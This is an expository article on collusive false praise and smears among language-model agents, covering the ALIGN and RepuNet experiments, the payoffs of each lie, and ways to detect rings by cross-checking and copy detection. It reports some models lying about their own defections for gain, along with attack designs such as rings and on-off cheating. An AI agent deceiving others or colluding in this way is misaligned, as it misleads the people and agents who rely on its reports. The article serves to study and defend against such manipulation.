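# Collusive false praise and smears among AI agents, and how a community can detect and discount them

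## How AI agents judge one another by shared reports

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as buying a service or hiring another agent for part of a job. When many people and firms run such agents, each agent keeps meeting others it has never dealt with, and a first meeting reveals little about whether the other agent will do what it agreed to do. But the agent can read reports from the other agent's earlier partners. A report here is a message by one agent about how another agent behaved, which other agents can read. An agent's reputation is what the community believes about it from these reports.

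An agent can falsely report that another agent behaved well (false praise) or badly (a smear). A group of agents that coordinate their false reports, called a ring, can use false praise to protect its members and smears to ruin honest agents. How much harm a ring can do depends on how reports produce cooperation, and game theory gives the most exact account of that.

### Helping those who have helped others

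Two agents that meet repeatedly can keep each other honest without reports through direct reciprocity, in which each helps as long as the other helped last time. This fails among agents that rarely meet the same partner twice, because a cheated agent rarely gets the chance to withhold help in return. Indirect reciprocity, which means helping those who have helped others, can take its place. An agent that helps a stranger may later receive help from a third agent because of it. The third agent has to learn what happened in a meeting it did not attend, and reports provide that information.

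In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked whether language-model agents can sustain indirect reciprocity through shared reports when each pursues only its own payoff. They also tested their framework, ALIGN (Agentic Linguistic Gossip Network), against two colluding liars.

### The repeated donation game

ALIGN's main testbed is a standard game from the theory of cooperation. Each round randomly pairs a donor with a recipient. If the donor cooperates, it loses $c$ and the recipient gains $b$. If it defects, neither payoff changes. Zhu and colleagues set $c = 1$ and $b = 5$, so each donation takes one unit from the donor but adds four to the community's total. Each agent then takes the other role in its next match, and no pair ever meets twice.

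Only the donor and the recipient see what the donor did. The recipient then posts a public message about it in one of five tones, and every agent can read that message for the rest of the game.

The experiments used nine agents and 36 rounds, one for each pair of agents. Each agent met each of the others once, acting as donor in four rounds and as recipient in four. In a fully cooperative community, an agent loses 4 by donating and gains 20 from the others' donations. A lone defector that nobody reported would gain the same 20 and lose nothing.

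### When reports can sustain cooperation

The results below concern subgame-perfect equilibria. A set of strategies is a subgame-perfect equilibrium if, at every point in the game and whatever has happened before, no agent can gain by changing its strategy while the others keep theirs.

Suppose everyone knows which round is the last. A donor in that round has no further use for a good reputation, so it defects. Donors in the round before can foresee this, so a good reputation is worthless to them too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Universal defection is therefore the only equilibrium, even when agents share reports.

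Now let the game go on without end, but without reports. The donor's choice remains between it and a recipient it will never see again. Giving costs $c$ and buys nothing, so donors defect. Zhu and colleagues prove this on the assumption that other agents react only to public information, which is a real restriction. A cheated recipient could take its loss out on the next stranger, who does the same to another, until the wave of defection reaches the agent that started it. Their proof leaves such chains out. (A chain like that would also punish a lot of innocent agents on its way, so it is a poor substitute for reports.)

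Cooperation becomes possible once the whole community can observe what donors do. Let every donor give to recipients with a clean record and refuse those who have ever defected. A donor that cooperates then pays $c$ now, receives $b$ in its next match, pays $c$ in the one after, and so on. Later payoffs count for less: the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, is the present worth of one unit that arrives a round later. The stream is worth

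$$-c + \gamma b - \gamma^2 c + \gamma^3 b - \dots = \frac{\gamma b - c}{1 - \gamma^2}$$

A donor that defects pays nothing and gets nothing from then on, which is worth 0. Cooperating is at least as good whenever

$$\gamma \geq \frac{c}{b}$$

A self-interested agent should help only if the help it can expect in its next match, discounted for the wait, is worth at least the cost of helping now. With a cost of 1 and a benefit of 5, the discount factor must be at least 0.2, and ALIGN's default of 0.99 is well above that. At 0.1, the stream of payoffs is worth about −0.5, so the agent should defect.

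Agents can rely on reports instead of watching every interaction. If every recipient truthfully reports in a public log what its donor did, the log contains the same information everyone would have had by watching, and the condition on $\gamma$ stays the same.

Cooperation can last under this condition, but it is not guaranteed, because universal defection is also an equilibrium at any discount factor. If donors ignore the log, a good reputation earns nothing, and an agent that starts giving on its own loses one unit each time. Cooperation also collapses if recipients post untruthful messages, because donors then have no reason to earn a good record. The theory does not determine which outcome a community will reach, so that question has to be answered empirically.

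### The reporter's missing stake

The cooperative equilibrium depends on recipients reporting truthfully. In the proof by Zhu and colleagues, others treat an agent according to what its recipients have posted about it, so what the agent posts about its own donors has no effect on its payoff. Zhu and colleagues conclude that honest reporting is incentive-compatible. This is right in the weak sense that no lie raises the recipient's payoff, but telling the truth does not raise it either. The equilibrium therefore needs every recipient to tell the truth despite being indifferent between truth and lies.

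That support is weak, because any outside reason to lie, such as a share in the profits of the agent under review, is enough to outweigh it. The definition of equilibrium also covers only one agent deviating at a time, whereas the members of a ring deviate together. The theorem therefore gives no protection against a ring, even when the theorem's condition on the discount factor holds.

The proof has a second gap, which concerns the donor who has to punish a defector. When a donor with a clean record meets a recipient whom the log marks as a defector, the strategy requires the donor to refuse. The recipient then truthfully posts "defect", so the donor is also marked as a defector and gets nothing from then on. If the donor had donated instead, it would have kept a clean record worth about 198 units at the default settings. A self-interested donor would therefore donate, so the threat against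 defectors is not credible as the proof states it. Zhu and colleagues do not work through this case.

A harsher rule, under which everyone stops giving forever after any defection, removes the punisher's problem but gives a recipient who saw a defection a reason to hide it, because an honest report would also stop others from giving to it. The better fix is the second-order norm, an old idea from the theory of indirect reciprocity, which bases an agent's standing on whom it helped or refused as well as on whether it helped. A one-sentence report can state that an agent refused a defector, but readers given only a label would have to look up the recipient's record to learn this.

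### How ALIGN's agents write and read reports

Each ALIGN agent has two modules, both prompts to a language model. The action module reads the agent's private memory and the public log and decides whether to donate. The gossip module writes the report when the agent has been the recipient. It picks one of five tones and adds a message of under 150 words: praising (gratitude), neutral (a matter-of-fact account), mocking (sarcasm), complaint (mild disappointment) or criticism (a harsh verdict). After each interaction, a reflection step reviews what the agent knows and stores the result in its memory.

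The prompts describe every agent as self-interested, far-sighted and rational, and do not instruct it to cooperate. But they hint fairly broadly at cooperation by mentioning that future agents may base their behaviour on past messages. They also describe the rounds as continuing indefinitely, although nine agents run out of new partners after 36 rounds.

Zhu and colleagues ran eight models five times each. They also replaced the written messages with a 1 or a 0, first with an agreed meaning (1 for approval, 0 for warning) and then with none. The table gives the share of donors' turns in the unending game that ended in a donation.

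| Model | No reports | Written reports in five tones | Digit, agreed meaning | Digit, no agreed meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 0% | 100% | 100% | 82% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% | 99% | 20% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 0% | 73% | 56% | 3% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 0% | 69% | 36% | 19% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 0% | 94% | 100% | 87% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% | 100% | 99% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% | 81% | 10% |
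| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% | 47% | 26% |

Reports matter, since six of the eight models never donated without them and all eight donated most of the time with them. But not all the models cooperate for the reasons the theory gives. DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner follows the incentives closely. With written reports, it never donated when the prompt announced a last round or when the discount factor was 0.1, but it donated 80% of the time at 0.5 and 100% at 0.99. GPT-4o mini donated 96% of the time in the game with a known end and every time at a discount factor of 0.1, where giving is a losing move. Its 99% in the table more likely reflects a habit of giving than a response to reputation. Zhu and colleagues caution that some of the cooperation may come from social conventions the models absorbed in training.

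They also conclude that digits cannot fully replace written reports, but the evidence for this is mixed. Several models, o4-mini above all, did much worse when the digits had no agreed meaning. When the digits had one, four models did worse than with written reports, but none of the gaps is much larger than its standard error, and DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat did slightly better with the digit. The experiment firmly supports the conclusion that agents need a shared reading of a report. Prose may also have an advantage over an agreed signal, and the punisher's problem is a reason to expect one, but five runs per model are too few to establish it.

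Some agents sent false reports even though nobody had set them up to lie. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite thanked a donor for cooperating when that donor had just defected. Qwen3-235B-Instruct condemned a donor that had given, and advised others to withhold help from it. Under the rules of the game, neither message lowered the payoff of the agent that sent it, so both are practical examples of the recipient's indifference described in the proof.

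### Private gossip and numerical scores

Agents can also pass reports privately instead of through a public log. *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025) presents RepuNet, a reputation system for multi-agent systems (MASs). Each agent keeps its own database of opinions, and a dissatisfied or delighted agent picks a single listener to tell. The listener rates the story's credibility on a five-point scale, based on the teller's reputation and how much earlier gossip the listener found unbelievable. Agents can also meet again and cut ties with partners they distrust. In a prisoner's dilemma among 20 agents, half of them described as altruistic, cooperation reached 93% with the full system, 90% without gossip and 9% with neither gossip nor reputations. Gossip added little there, probably because agents could learn from repeated dealings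 with one another, which ALIGN's rules forbid. A false story told privately reaches only one listener at a time, but the agent it concerns has no public text to answer, and other witnesses may never hear of it.

Numerical scores, unlike written logs, reduce a report to something a program can add up, as in ERC-8004, a registry standard for agents on the Ethereum blockchain. *Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents* (2026) describes a method in which each agent starts from its own numerical evidence about a peer and adds other agents' figures, multiplied by a weight meant to keep hearsay from drowning out direct observation. Scores are easy to combine and compare, but a low score could belong to an agent that cheats or to one that refused to deal with a cheat. *AgentReputation* (2026), a proposed framework for agents that do software work, tries to keep some of the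 context by tying reputation to the kind of task and to how the work was verified. Both scores and written logs depend on agents being unable to shed their names easily. Where new identities are easy to get, a bad record loses much of its force, a long-standing result on online markets that *Tempting the Agent* (2026) extends to markets of AI agents.

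## False praise and smears: what each lie does and what it earns

False praise and smears are much older than language models. In *Mechanisms for Coping with Unfair Ratings and Discriminatory Behavior*, Dellarocas (2000) warned that online ratings lose their predictive value when buyers conspire to rate sellers unfairly. Buyers have reason to rate a seller too high if they are conspiring with it and too low if they are conspiring against it.

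The two lies are usually called ballot stuffing (false praise) and bad-mouthing (smears), but researchers use these terms inconsistently. *Trust and Reputation in Data Sharing* (Wu and Konstantinidis, 2025), a survey of reputation systems, treats ballot stuffing as another word for self-promotion. *A Dynamic Framework of Reputation Systems for an Agent Mediated e-market* (Gaur and Sharma, 2011) uses it for a group raising or lowering someone else's reputation, which includes smears.

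### Errors, grudges and boasts

A false report is a lie only if the reporter knew it was false. When Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite thanked a donor that had just defected, it misinformed readers of the log just as a bribed reporter would have. Readers can tell mistakes from collusion only by comparing many reports, because honest mistakes should affect friends and strangers alike, while a ring's false reports keep favouring the same few agents.

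Two reports can also conflict when both are true. Besides conspiring buyers, Dellarocas considered sellers that give some buyers better service than others. An agent that treats its partners unequally will receive both honest praise and honest complaints, so conflicting reports in the log do not prove that anyone lied.

Retaliation is a hostile report made in response to an earlier injury. It may be true, and when it is false it is a smear that one agent with a private grievance can make without a ring. How much retaliation a community sees depends on who may report on whom. In the donation game, only the recipient reports and the pair never meets again, so a donor cannot retaliate against its critic. Zhu and colleagues also ran a prisoner's dilemma in which both players choose simultaneously and then report on each other. In that game, a player that has just defected can expect a complaint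 and file one of its own, leaving readers with two accusations and no neutral witness.

An agent self-promotes by lying about its own conduct. Zhu and colleagues tested this by letting donors publish an account of what they had done, next to the recipient's report. DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner still donated every time and always told the truth about it, and o4-mini came close. But Qwen3-235B-Instruct, which had donated 69% of the time when only recipients reported, stopped donating and told the truth about its own action in only 36% of rounds. Kimi-K2-Instruct's donation rate fell from 73% to 22%, and LLaMA 4 Maverick's from 94% to 15%. LLaMA's rate of truthful self-reports was also 15%, which suggests that it claimed to have cooperated nearly every time it defected.

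Zhu and colleagues conclude that cooperation survives for most models, which is fair for five of the eight, but three collapses are a lot for such a small change in the rules. One of Qwen's recorded explanations shows the bet behind the lie. It expected the recipient to contradict its claim, and hoped that readers would not know what to make of two conflicting reports. (Zhu and colleagues note that the liars ended up with lower payoffs for themselves.)

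Readers can discount self-promotion on sight because the author's stake is obvious. Members of a ring hide that stake by praising each other, so claims that nobody would believe from the agent itself look like independent testimony.

### What an attack model has to specify

Allahbakhsh and Ignjatovic (2012), in *Rating through Voting*, distinguish unfair ratings by individuals from those coordinated by a group, and consider the coordinated kind harder to deal with. The danger a colluding ring poses depends on its size, when its members may report, whether they can talk privately, and how they behave when they are not writing reports. A description of an attack must include these details before anyone can test it.

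The two attackers in ALIGN made up 22% of a community of nine. But readers see a ring's share of the reports about a particular agent, which can be far higher than its share of the community. Allahbakhsh and Ignjatovic designed their method for cases where colluders are a minority overall but a large majority of the voters on a single product. Counting a ring's members is even harder if one party can run several identities.

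The right to report matters at least as much. Suppose that liars, like everyone else in ALIGN's donation game, may post only as recipients. Each of the two is a recipient in four rounds, which gives them eight reports out of 36. The two meet only once, so one of those eight reports can be false praise for the other, and the remaining seven concern honest donors. Since no liar meets the same donor twice, the seven hostile reports fall on at least four different agents, and possibly on all seven honest members of the community. (If a donor refuses an exposed liar, the liar can post "defect" without even lying.)

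If liars may instead post whenever they like, these limits disappear. Zhu and colleagues describe attackers who falsely praise each other. The ordinary rules would not allow this, since only one of the pair could be the recipient when they met, but the paper does not specify whether the attackers had extra freedom to post. The omission matters because resisting a ring that can flood the log is much harder than resisting one that gets eight messages.

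Two agents with a standing instruction to praise each other and criticise everyone else can follow it without a private channel. They need one, or a detailed agreement in advance, if they want to give matching accounts of the same event or pick their targets as the game unfolds.

ALIGN's attackers also defected at every opportunity, which makes them easier to catch because every honest agent that receives nothing from them learns firsthand that they defect. A more careful ring would include members that cooperate in every interaction and lie only in their reports. Wu and Konstantinidis describe a related pattern, the on-off attack, in which an agent behaves badly only occasionally, so that the system treats the bad acts as temporary errors. We can learn little about either strategy from a test against constant defectors. The test also doesn't show whether agents would start lying without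 being instructed to, though there is some separate evidence on this.

### What a good reputation is worth

The donation game puts a price on each lie. At ALIGN's default values, an agent that starts as a donor can expect about 198 from cooperating if everyone reports it truthfully, and 0 once everyone regards it as a defector. Now suppose that it never donates, but every recipient reports that it did. It receives the same donations as a cooperator and saves the cost of its own, so its future is worth

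$$\frac{\gamma b}{1 - \gamma^2} = \frac{0.99 \times 5}{1 - 0.99^2} \approx 249$$

For an agent that is still deciding how to behave, a lifetime of false praise is therefore worth about 50 more than honest cooperation, or a quarter more. Once the agent has defected, continued false praise is worth the full 249, because a truthful report would reduce its future earnings to 0. The recipient has just missed out on 5 units and gains nothing from telling the truth, so a wide range of bribes would leave both better off. Such trade does exist among people. Allahbakhsh and Ignjatovic cite a study that found that some eBay sellers improved their reputations by buying or selling feedback.

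A smear does its damage after the victim has already given up a unit to donate. If the smear makes every later donor refuse, the victim ends with −1 instead of the 198 it could have expected. The victim can read the log too, and if it is self-interested it will stop donating, since it would lose another unit each time and gain nothing. If it kept donating, its total would fall to about −50. Once it stops, its later recipients truthfully report that it defected. A successful smear therefore creates real evidence for itself, and anyone who reads the log late sees one false report followed by a string of accurate ones.

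By the same numbers, a recipient could threaten a donor with a loss of about 199 straight after the donation, while losing nothing itself. Zhu and colleagues do not consider blackmail, and their game has no way to pay a blackmailer, but agents in a real market could send money.

### Who profits from a smear

The liar receives none of what the victim loses. In the donation game, a smear can even lower the liar's own payoff, because a victim that stops giving leaves the liar with one fewer donor to meet later. An agent that smears others must therefore have some motive other than its own payoff in this game.

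The most obvious motive for a smear is rivalry. Allahbakhsh and Ignjatovic describe providers that give competitors' products low scores, and where buyers can choose among sellers, the victim's lost sales go to other sellers. If readers judge a report by its author's reputation, a smear can also protect a defector, because discrediting an honest witness weakens everything that witness has written about the ring. Some attackers may simply want to do better than honest agents. Zhu and colleagues measured the success of their attack by the gap between honest agents' average payoff and the attackers'. By that measure, a smear that lowers honest agents' payoff can help the ring even if the ring's own payoff doesn't rise.

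How much a bad reputation hurts an agent also depends on how the community uses it. ALIGN includes a market in which a seller makes a high- or low-quality product and a buyer orders a customised or a standardised version. A seller of high-quality goods earns 2 on a customised order and nothing on a standardised one, while a seller of low-quality goods earns 3 on a customised order and 1 on a standardised one. Buyers do best to order the customised version if they expect high quality and the standardised version if they expect low quality.

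False praise therefore lets a low-quality seller earn 3 per sale instead of the 1 it would earn if buyers knew the truth. The deceived buyer gets 0, but would have got 1 with a truthful warning. A smear cuts a high-quality seller's profit from 2 to 0 if it keeps its quality high, but only to 1 if it switches to low quality. As in the donation game, the smeared seller does best by switching, which makes the smear true. Unlike in that game, a distrusted seller still earns something, because buyers order a cheaper product instead of refusing to deal.

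### Three ways to combine reports

So far, a single report, true or false, has decided how others treat an agent. In practice, readers find several reports about the same agent and need a rule for combining them. The proof by Zhu and colleagues relies on a very strict rule, under which donors permanently refuse any agent with even one criticism on its record. Similarly, in Gaur and Sharma's model, a buyer never again considers a new seller that cheats before reaching a minimum reputation. Such a rule is fairly safe when the buyer relies on its own experience, which nobody else can forge, but it becomes dangerous when a stranger's report is enough to trigger it.

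The opposite rule would clear any agent with at least one piece of praise. Majority rule falls between these extremes, with donors refusing an agent only if it has more criticisms than pieces of praise.

Zhu and colleagues do not compare such rules, but the comparison is easy to make with their payoffs. The table gives an agent's total payoff when exactly one report about it is false, except in the last column, where no report is false. It assumes that all other agents are in good standing, that an agent with no record counts as being in good standing, and that readers excuse a donor for refusing an agent in bad standing. Without the lie, the honest agent would get 198 and the constant defector 0 under every rule.

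| Rule | Honest agent after a smear on its first donation | Constant defector after false praise for its first defection | Best possible payoff when every report is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| One criticism condemns | −1 | 5 | 198 |
| One praise acquits | 194 | 249 | 248 |
| Majority | 194 | 10 | 223 |

Under the one-criticism rule, an honest agent that is smeared loses all further donations. False praise gets a defector only one more donation before an honest recipient reports its next defection. The defector could keep receiving donations through false praise only if it never defected on anyone outside the ring.

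The one-praise rule reverses this. The honest agent misses a single donation, worth 4.95, and recovers as soon as its next recipient praises it. A defector needs only one friend to praise it once, and no number of truthful complaints can hurt it afterwards. Which lie does more harm therefore depends on the rule a community uses to combine reports.

The two strict rules are still not equally good. The one-praise rule fails even in a community without liars, because an agent can donate once, earn its praise honestly and never give again. This yields a payoff of 248, compared with 198 for continued cooperation, so every self-interested agent would do it and donations would stop. The one-criticism rule gives agents the right incentive as long as reports are true, but it fails when reports are false, whether through malice or a model's mistake. In a community like ALIGN's, two liars could make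 seven hostile reports, enough to ruin between four and seven of the seven honest agents.

Majority rule limits the effect of both lies. The smear again causes one missed donation, and the false praise brings in two donations, because a record with one praise and one criticism still counts as good. But majority rule also leaves room for some cheating. An agent that alternates between donating and defecting never has more criticisms than praise, so it keeps its good standing without anyone lying for it. This is the on-off attack again, and here it earns about 223, which is 25 more than honest cooperation.

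Under majority rule, a lie's success depends on the number of honest witnesses. Suppose a ring has $k$ members, readers count one vote per reporter, and $h$ honest agents have reported truthfully on the target. If every member votes, a smear succeeds when $k > h$. False praise for a member that always defects succeeds when $k - 1 \geq h$, since the member cannot vote for itself and a tie is enough. These conditions are equivalent for whole numbers, so both lies require the same ring size. Readers should count reporters instead of reports, because otherwise one liar with unlimited messages could outvote any number of witnesses.

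New agents are the least protected because they have the fewest witnesses. If both of ALIGN's attackers smeared every donor they met and could post only as recipients, the first report about an honest agent would have a one-in-four chance of being a smear. By the fourth report, the attackers could no longer outvote the honest reporters, because each attacker would have met the agent at most once. An agent would stay exposed for longer if the ring were larger or the liars posted more often, so Allahbakhsh and Ignjatovic reject a plain majority and give more weight to voters who usually agree with the community.

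Designers have guarded against smears more often than against false praise. Among 19 reputation systems for vehicles, connected devices, software agents and file-sharing networks, Wu and Konstantinidis list ten with some protection against bad-mouthing (smears), but only four with protection against ballot stuffing (false praise) and five against collusion. Focusing on smears makes sense where one bad report can exclude an agent, but it leaves false praise, the more profitable lie, unguarded where good reports easily outweigh bad ones.

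## Checking reports against one another: the reasoning and its premises

Majority rule counts every reporter equally, regardless of what each could know or whether some work together. An agent can do better by cross-checking, which means comparing a report with its own experience and with other agents' reports. Zhu and colleagues call this cross-validation and say it is why ALIGN's agents can withstand untruthful messages. Cross-checking works by finding contradictions, some of which are much more informative than others.

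### What a contradiction reveals

The strongest evidence an agent can find is a false report about itself. When Qwen3-235B-Instruct condemned a donor that had given, other readers had to decide whether to believe the message, but the donor knew it was wrong. The donor's only remaining doubt was whether the author had lied or made a mistake. Suppose that honest reporters are right 90% of the time. An honest author would then wrongly condemn a generous donor one time in ten, while an author that smears everyone would do it every time. A single false report therefore multiplies the odds that its author is a habitual liar by ten. (The odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is not.)

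A report about an agent the reader has dealt with is weaker evidence. If X cheated the reader and another agent praises X, the praise may still be honest, because X may have treated that agent better. If an agent that cheats one partner cheats the next 80% of the time, an honest reporter would praise X 26% of the time: 18% because X behaved well and the reporter got it right, and 8% because X cheated and the reporter got it wrong. A ring member would praise X every time, so the praise roughly quadruples the odds that its author belongs to X's ring. If the same author praises three agents that have each cheated the reader, the odds rise almost sixtyfold.

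The victim of a smear recognises it at once, but false praise for a ring member pleases the agent it describes, so the only outsiders who can recognise it are those the member has cheated.

Direct reciprocity requires partners to meet again, but checking reports does not. An agent that has caught a false report can doubt the author's other reports, because they remain in the log under the author's name. In ALIGN's donation game, for example, a smeared donor can doubt the three other reports that the liar writes as a recipient.

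The donor will find it harder to convince anyone else of what it knows for certain. It has no right of reply, and even if it had one, a real defector would issue the same denial, so others could not tell from the denial whether it was true.

When a reader finds two conflicting reports about a stranger, X, one author may be lying or mistaken. But both may also be right, since X may treat its partners unequally or may have changed, like the smeared donor that stops giving. Even if X always behaves the same way, the reader learns only that one of the two authors is wrong, not which one. To learn more, the reader needs more reports and some idea of which authors might be working together.

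### Five reports about a stranger

Suppose three agents praise X and two criticise it. The reader has dealt with none of these five agents, and before reading their reports it considers X equally likely to be good or bad. Honest reporters are right 90% of the time, whether X is good or bad.

Bayes' rule compares how probable these five reports would be if X were good with how probable they would be if X were bad. Assume first that all five reporters are honest and form their judgements independently. If X is good, the three praisers are right and the two critics are wrong, which has probability $0.9^3 \times 0.1^2 = 0.00729$. If X is bad, the praisers are wrong and the critics are right, which has probability $0.1^3 \times 0.9^2 = 0.00081$. Since both possibilities started out equally likely,

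$$P(\text{bad}) = \frac{0.00081}{0.00729 + 0.00081} = 0.10$$

Two of the praises cancel the two criticisms, leaving one praise from a reporter that is right 90% of the time.

A reader might suspect that the three praisers are a ring that always praises X. If they are, their praise is no evidence about X, because they would have given it regardless, so only the two critics' reports count.

| | Probability of the five reports if X is good | Probability of the five reports if X is bad |
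|---|---|---|
| All five reporters are honest | 0.00729 | 0.00081 |
| The three praisers are a ring | $1 \times 0.1^2 = 0.01$ | $1 \times 0.9^2 = 0.81$ |

Let $s$ be the probability that the reader gave to the ring before reading the reports. Weighting the rows by $1 - s$ and $s$ gives

$$P(\text{bad}) = \frac{0.81s + 0.00081(1-s)}{\left[0.81s + 0.00081(1-s)\right] + \left[0.01s + 0.00729(1-s)\right]}$$

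With a suspicion of 1%, the first bracket is $0.0081 + 0.0008 = 0.0089$ and the second is $0.0001 + 0.0072 = 0.0073$. The chance that X is bad is $0.0089 / 0.0162$, or about 55%. With a suspicion of 10%, the brackets are 0.0817 and 0.0076, and the chance rises to about 92%.

Such a small suspicion matters so much because honest reporters who are right 90% of the time rarely split three to two. This exact set of reports has a probability of about 0.4% if everyone is honest, averaged over a good and a bad X, and 41% if the praisers are a ring. Reading the reports therefore raises a 1% suspicion of a ring to 51%, and if there is a ring, X is almost certainly bad. X is more likely bad than good once the initial suspicion exceeds 0.8%. Majority rule would have left X in good standing by three votes to two.

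This calculation is valid only if the 1% applies to these three agents before the reader sees that they praised X. Suppose the reader instead thinks there is a 1% chance that some three of the five reporters are a ring, but has no idea which three. There are ten ways to choose three agents out of five, so each trio gets only 0.1%, and the chance that X is bad is 18% instead of 55%. A reader that picks out the praisers afterwards and assigns them the full 1% counts the same evidence twice. The extra suspicion must come from other evidence, such as catching one of the three in a lie about the reader itself.

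### Four premises

The argument has four premises: some reports are honest, agents' experiences overlap, honest reporters err independently, and a reader can suspect the ring without suspecting its honest critics just as much. If any of these is false, the same arithmetic can mislead the reader.

The reasoning depends on some reports being honest. Without the two critics in the example, the reader has only the three praises and a 10% suspicion of a ring, and the chance that X is bad is 12%. Even if the reader were sure that the praisers were a ring, the chance would only return to the 50% it started from, because suspicion can cancel the praise but cannot show that X cheats. One honest critic would raise the 12% to 55%, but the reader has no such critic if X has cheated only agents that have not yet reported it.

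The share of reports an agent can check against its own experience depends heavily on the size of the community. By the end of ALIGN's 36 rounds, each agent can read 32 reports written by others. Four concern the agent itself, and 12 concern the four donors whose choices it saw as a recipient. It can check these 16 reports, half of the total. The other 16 concern agents it met only as a donor, so it never saw how they act as donors themselves. In a community of 1,000 agents that each have eight meetings, the log would contain 4,000 reports, and each agent could still check only 16 of them. ALIGN's test against colluding liars therefore used a community where cross-checking was unusually easy.

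The reporters' errors need to be independent because three reporters that always make the same mistakes provide no more evidence than one. Suppose the three praisers honestly misjudge X in the same way, perhaps because they all run the same language model and that model overrates X's work. The reader then effectively has one report of praise against two of criticism. The probability of these reports becomes $0.9 \times 0.1^2 = 0.009$ if X is good and $0.1 \times 0.9^2 = 0.081$ if X is bad, so the chance that X is bad is 90% instead of 10%.

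Reports also depend on one another when reporters read the log before they write, as ALIGN's agents do. In one message, an agent running DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner condemned another agent's "repeated defection, including in this round", though the game's rules let the two meet only once. It had presumably read about the earlier defections in the log. Its report is therefore partly hearsay, and a reader that treats it as first-hand evidence of those defections counts them twice.

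The last premise requires the reader to have some reason to suspect one side more than the other. Suppose the reader also gives a 1% chance that the two critics are a ring that always criticises X. The chance that X is bad then falls from 55% to 38%. If the reader gives each side a 10% chance of being a ring, it falls from 92% to 51%, and the reader has learned almost nothing from five reports. A ring can therefore gain by making readers suspect its honest critics.

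### Estimating facts and reliability together

So far we have assumed the reader knows that honest reporters are right 90% of the time. In practice, it has to estimate each reporter's reliability from the reports themselves. Database researchers face the same problem when websites disagree about plain facts, and they call their solutions truth discovery. The problem is circular, because the reader needs the facts to tell which sources are reliable and needs reliable sources to establish the facts. Truth-discovery methods start with a guess, such as equal trust in every source, and work out the most probable facts. They then rescore each source by how well its claims match those facts, and repeat both steps until the results settle.

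In the method that Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2009), in *Integrating Conflicting Data*, developed, a source's vote has the weight

$$\ln \frac{nA}{1 - A}$$

where $A$ is the source's accuracy and $n$ is the number of possible false answers. A verdict of good or bad leaves only one false answer. A reporter that is right 90% of the time then gets a weight of 2.2, one that is right 60% of the time gets 0.4, and a coin-flipper gets 0. One good reporter thus outweighs five mediocre ones.

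Allahbakhsh and Ignjatovic run a similar loop on product ratings, but they score voters by agreement with the community. They weight each vote by the voter's score raised to a power. They found that powers below 1.5 gave too little protection against unfair voters, while large ones left honest voters with less popular judgements with little influence, so they chose 2.

Both kinds of score reward agreement, which is dangerous when some sources agree because they copy each other. *Data Fusion* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2015) gives an example in which five sources list the employers of five researchers. One source is right about all five, another about three and a third about two. The other two copy the third, and one of them adds mistakes. A plain vote among the first three sources gets four employers right and ties on the fifth. When the two copiers are included, the vote gets three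 employers wrong.

Weighting the sources by accuracy does not help here and can make things worse. The copied source and its faithful copy agree with the majority most often, so they look the most accurate and gain even more weight. Dong and colleagues simulated collections in which 80% of the sources were copiers, and found that methods that weighted sources by accuracy without looking for copying did worse than a plain vote. Similarly, a large enough ring of agents could earn excellent reliability scores just by agreeing with one another.

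### Detecting copied claims

The remedy is to look for shared mistakes. Reliable sources often agree because they are both right, so agreement on a true answer says little about copying. But a question usually has many wrong answers, and two independent sources will rarely pick the same one. If each source is wrong with probability $\varepsilon$ and there are $n$ equally likely false answers, two independent sources give the same false answer with probability

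$$\frac{\varepsilon^2}{n}$$

If one source copies a share $c$ of its answers from the other, the probability is

$$\varepsilon c + (1 - c)\frac{\varepsilon^2}{n}$$

which is far larger when errors are rare and false answers are many.

The method estimates copying and the facts together, over repeated rounds. In the example of the five sources, the two best sources are honest but share three answers, so the method at first puts the probability of copying between them at 87%, compared with 99% within the group that really does copy. Once it has estimated the likely facts, everything the honest pair shares turns out to be true, and their probability of copying falls to 18%. The probability stays high for the copiers because they share false answers. At this stage the method gets four of the five employers right, and weighting the sources by accuracy corrects the last one. The final estimates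 of the sources' accuracy are 97%, 61%, 40%, 40% and 21%, close to the true values of 100%, 60%, 40%, 40% and 20%.

Copy detection can thus give a reader reason to suspect a ring more than its honest critics. How well this works with reports about agents depends on what the reports contain. Dong and colleagues assume more than one possible false answer, but if a report can only be "good" or "bad", any two reporters that are wrong about X must agree. The table applies their formulas to two reporters that are wrong 10% of the time, with a copier repeating 80% of its claims.

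| What the two reporters share | Suspicion of copying, starting from 1% |
|---|---|
| One false verdict (good or bad) | 8% |
| Three false verdicts about different agents | 85% |
| One false detail, out of 100 equally likely ones | 89% |
| Ten true verdicts | 2% |

A single invented detail that appears in two reports is therefore stronger evidence of collusion than three matching false verdicts. This favors written reports over scores, which have no room for details. But the reader must know that the verdict or detail is false, which again requires overlapping experience. In a small community, there may also be too little to compare. For example, if ALIGN's two attackers could post only as recipients, they could smear at most three of the same donors.

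A reader that suspects copying can discount the reports rather than discard them. Dong and colleagues count the first source in full and multiply each later source's vote by the probability that it is independent of those already counted. Suppose the reader gives a 90% probability to copying between each pair of X's three praisers, again with 80% of claims copied. The second praiser then counts as 0.28 of a vote and the third as 0.08, so the three praises together are worth 1.36 votes, fewer than the two criticisms.

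This correction treats deliberate lies and innocent repetition alike. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) gives the example of Twitter users who pass on other people's observations as their own. It also describes harder cases, in which several sources copy the same original or a claim passes through a chain of copiers. If an honest agent repeated a rumour from the log, its report would lose weight just as a ring member's would. This discount is right for judging X, because neither report adds new evidence, but it would be a poor basis for punishing the reporter.

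### Copiers that hide

Dong and colleagues tested the method on 877 online bookstores that listed authors for 1,263 computer-science books. They checked the results for 100 books against the covers. A plain vote got 71% right, weighting stores by accuracy alone got 79%, copy detection alone got 83%, and the two together got 87%. Allowing for similar spellings raised this to 89%. Among the 2,916 pairs of stores with at least ten books in common, they also found 508 that probably depended on each other. This is good evidence that copy detection helps, but bookstores that copy a listing have little reason to disguise it.

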